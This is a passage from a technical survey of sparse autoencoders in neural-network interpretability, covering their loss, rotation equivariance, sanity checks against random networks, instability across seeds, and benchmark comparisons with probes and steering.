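2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the code z.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results, x̂ = zD + b.

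Each row of D is one latent's direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a ReLU as the sparsity rule and trained the SAE to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the absolute values of the activations, which equal the activations themselves because a ReLU's outputs are never negative. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

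The penalty also makes the activations too small. If a latent's correct value is a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K highest scores for each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

A sparse dictionary can produce three latents from two neurons, but it relies on few features being active at once. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, and b and c are zero. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 2, the activations are (2, 0) and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative scores, and the decoder returns (2, 0), which is correct. When features 1 and 2 both have a value of 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the scores are 1, 1 and −2, so the decoder returns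 (0.5, 0.87), which is half the correct length.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, view an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each latent's encoder weights detect a feature, as a probe's weights do, and its decoder direction is added when steering.

### Why an SAE needs no privileged basis

Suppose we rotate the activations, so that x becomes xR. We can adapt any SAE to them by replacing b with bR, E with RᵀE and D with DR. Because RRᵀ = I, the new scores are

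(xR − bR)RᵀE + c = (x − b)E + c

These scores are the same as the old ones, so any sparsity rule gives the same code and any penalty on the code has the same value. The new reconstruction is zDR + bR = x̂R, and its error is ‖xR − x̂R‖ = ‖x − x̂‖. The rotation also keeps the decoder's directions at length 1. Rotating an SAE along with the activations therefore leaves its loss unchanged, so the best SAE for the original activations, once rotated, is the best for the rotated ones.

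An SAE is thus equivariant to rotation. When the activations rotate, each latent's direction rotates with them, and the latent stays active on the same inputs. This is why, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an SAE from one Pythia model could work on another after a fitted rotation. The proof fails when a matrix M stretches some directions more than others. The encoder can undo M, but the reconstruction error becomes ‖(x − x̂)M‖, which gives more weight to the directions M stretches most.

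Principal components are equivariant too, but they depend only on variance. Halving neuron 1 turns the two-neuron diamond into a square with equal variance in every direction, so principal component analysis can't distinguish one pair of axes from another. An SAE can, because its sparsity penalty differs between them. Suppose it has four latents, two for each axis because codes can't be negative. If the latents lie along the neurons' axes, each of the four inputs needs one latent with a value of 1, and the activations sum to 4. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, each input needs two latents with a value of 0.71, and the sum is 5.66. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the first has the lower penalty.

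Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that principal component analysis also can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions. They warn, however, that the sparsest description is not always the most meaningful. A dictionary might have one latent for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant", and both should be active on "elephant". It is sparser for only the second to be active on that word, which leaves the first detecting words that begin with "e" except "elephant".

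In practice, the equivariance is only approximate. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs with Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes, so runs on original and rotated activations can produce different dictionaries even if the initial weights are rotated to match. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation before training would also break the equivariance. One could measure the effect by training SAEs on original and rotated activations and checking whether they differ more than SAEs trained with different random seeds do.

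### Features that no single neuron represents

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that several had specific causal roles that no single neuron had.

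Researchers first tried to make each neuron respond to a single feature by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in some cases only one. The neurons remained polysemantic. To see why, consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts the correct token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

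Stronger algorithms than SAEs exist for finding sparse dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they might recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should have roughly the same power to extract features as the model's own layers.

A clear example of features without their own neurons comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. It has a well-studied family of neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations have no corresponding neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the latents on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to these missing orientations.

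Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve latents and one double-curve latent. In SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent became weaker and the single-curve latents stronger, which suggests that the double-curve latent was a flaw of the first SAE. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a survey of the network. They are compatible with Cammarata's later claim that most neurons have one main function, since they could come from a few exceptions.

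### Readable latents from random networks

If SAEs recover what a network has learned, they should work much worse on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model described what activates the latent, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it.

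In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across layers. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token new random values every time it occurred. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

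The descriptions can still be correct, because even a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, which a latent can detect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high average score is therefore poor evidence of learned features unless the latents also respond to more than particular words.

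Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. SAEs with these restrictions scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

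| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probes on a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents start in random directions but can still turn a long way towards real features. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so each latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Still, the results show that an SAE gains little on these tests from finding the exact direction.

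Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four explained 71% of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions.

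### Different latents from different seeds

Two SAEs that differ only in their initial weights can learn very different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared if it is matched to the same latent in the other SAE whether the matching uses encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions, so any single run probably misses features that people could understand.

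Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of 0.7 or more with its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. This standard is looser than the one above because it ignores the encoder. They repeated the measurement with other sparsity rules:

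| Sparsity rule | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents tended to mention word fragments and punctuation. But these latents were not pure noise, because together those of one SAE covered almost the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differed.

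The equivariance proof explains how this can happen. If the activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane, rotating that plane leaves the data as a whole unchanged, so a rotated dictionary has the same loss on the same data. Sparsity then doesn't favor any of the rotated dictionaries, and each seed can settle on a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated something similar with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

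Allowing more latents to be active at once weakens the constraint that picks out particular directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent was active. Researchers may therefore be able to discard many unreliable latents without training a second SAE.

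More training makes latents more stable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. They built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to improve consistency within a single run by penalising the SAE's weights.

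Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which average description scores often do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. But latents that recur may not be the network's true features, because different runs can share the same bias. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty were the most consistent in the table but explained the least variance.

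### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary could be useful even if its latents are not the network's own units. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. Supervised methods had 144 examples per concept. In the detection test, each method had to recognise text that contained the concept. In the steering test, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

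| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

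Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the failures came from descriptions that pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' results. But choosing the latent this way didn't improve steering. The detection scores should also be treated with some caution, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

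Jørgensen and Hansen replied with a better way of labelling latents. They compared each latent's activity on Stack Exchange posts with users' tags for those posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting. In a causal test, strengthening the latent made the model write about the tag's topic for most of the pairs.

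However, prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on those in *AxBench*, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. They didn't run LoRA or the difference between class means on the new concepts, and the LoRA score they report is from *AxBench*. The reply shows that some latents steer well when the labels are right, but not whether they steer better than a direction computed directly from the same labels.

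For probing, the theoretical case for SAEs is stronger. SAE latents can't hold information that the activations lack, but Ng's result on penalties implies that a sparse probe can learn from fewer examples when the property lies along a few coordinates, which the latents should provide if they correspond to concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

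Researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five standard kinds of probe improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

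Readable latents helped diagnose individual probes. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent described as detecting objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical relations. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find spurious patterns and wrong labels in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

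### One dictionary for several models

Dictionaries can also help compare networks, and replacing neurons with latents often raises matching scores. However, separately trained SAEs still need their latents matched, and they differ between seeds. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by training one shared code for several models, each with its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, they encode one randomly chosen model's activations and use the resulting code to reconstruct every model's activations for the same images. A given latent therefore has the same meaning in all the models by construction.

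Rotating one model's activations does not essentially change the result of this method, because that model's encoder and decoder can rotate with them. Thasarathan and colleagues applied it to DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT), three image models trained in different ways. They found shared latents for features ranging from colours and textures to whole objects, and the most widely shared latents tended to be the most important for reconstruction. They also found latents specific to DINOv2. However, training rewards each code for predicting the other models' activations, so the amount of sharing partly reflects the method.

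Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, have the models share the directions as well. Fixed random matrices first give all the models' activations the same number of dimensions. One encoder then processes the activations from every model, and a learned gate divides each latent between a shared decoder and a private decoder for each model. On the same three models, the shared decoder alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private decoders raised this to 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about half the variance in CLIP, a model not used in training.

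The shared directions are less universal than these figures suggest. If an image had the same shared code in all three models, the shared decoder would return the same vector for each. But the random matrices put the models' activations in unrelated coordinates, and one vector can explain only about a third of the variance in three unrelated vectors of equal size. The codes must therefore differ between models to reach 54%, so the same concept probably uses partly different latents in each.

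### When a dictionary is worth training

Training an SAE makes most sense when nobody knows which features to look for, and the neurons either do no better than randomly rotated coordinates or have no specific effect when ablated. Residual-stream coordinates are likely to fail these tests, but many MLP neurons pass them.

SAEs take substantial compute to train, about 12 hours each on a high-end graphics processor in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. They also leave part of each activation unexplained. According to Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text often had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats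 had one.

Training a second dictionary from a different seed, and another on a randomly initialised copy of the network, is worthwhile because a good description alone is weak evidence that a latent is a feature of the network. Latents are much better candidates if they recur across seeds, respond to more than one or two tokens, and have a specific effect when ablated or strengthened.

If the property is known and labelled examples exist, a linear probe is the cheaper first test. In *AxBench*, generating the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent, and probes trained on them detected concepts better than SAE latents did. The difference between the class means, which can be used for steering, can be computed from the same examples.
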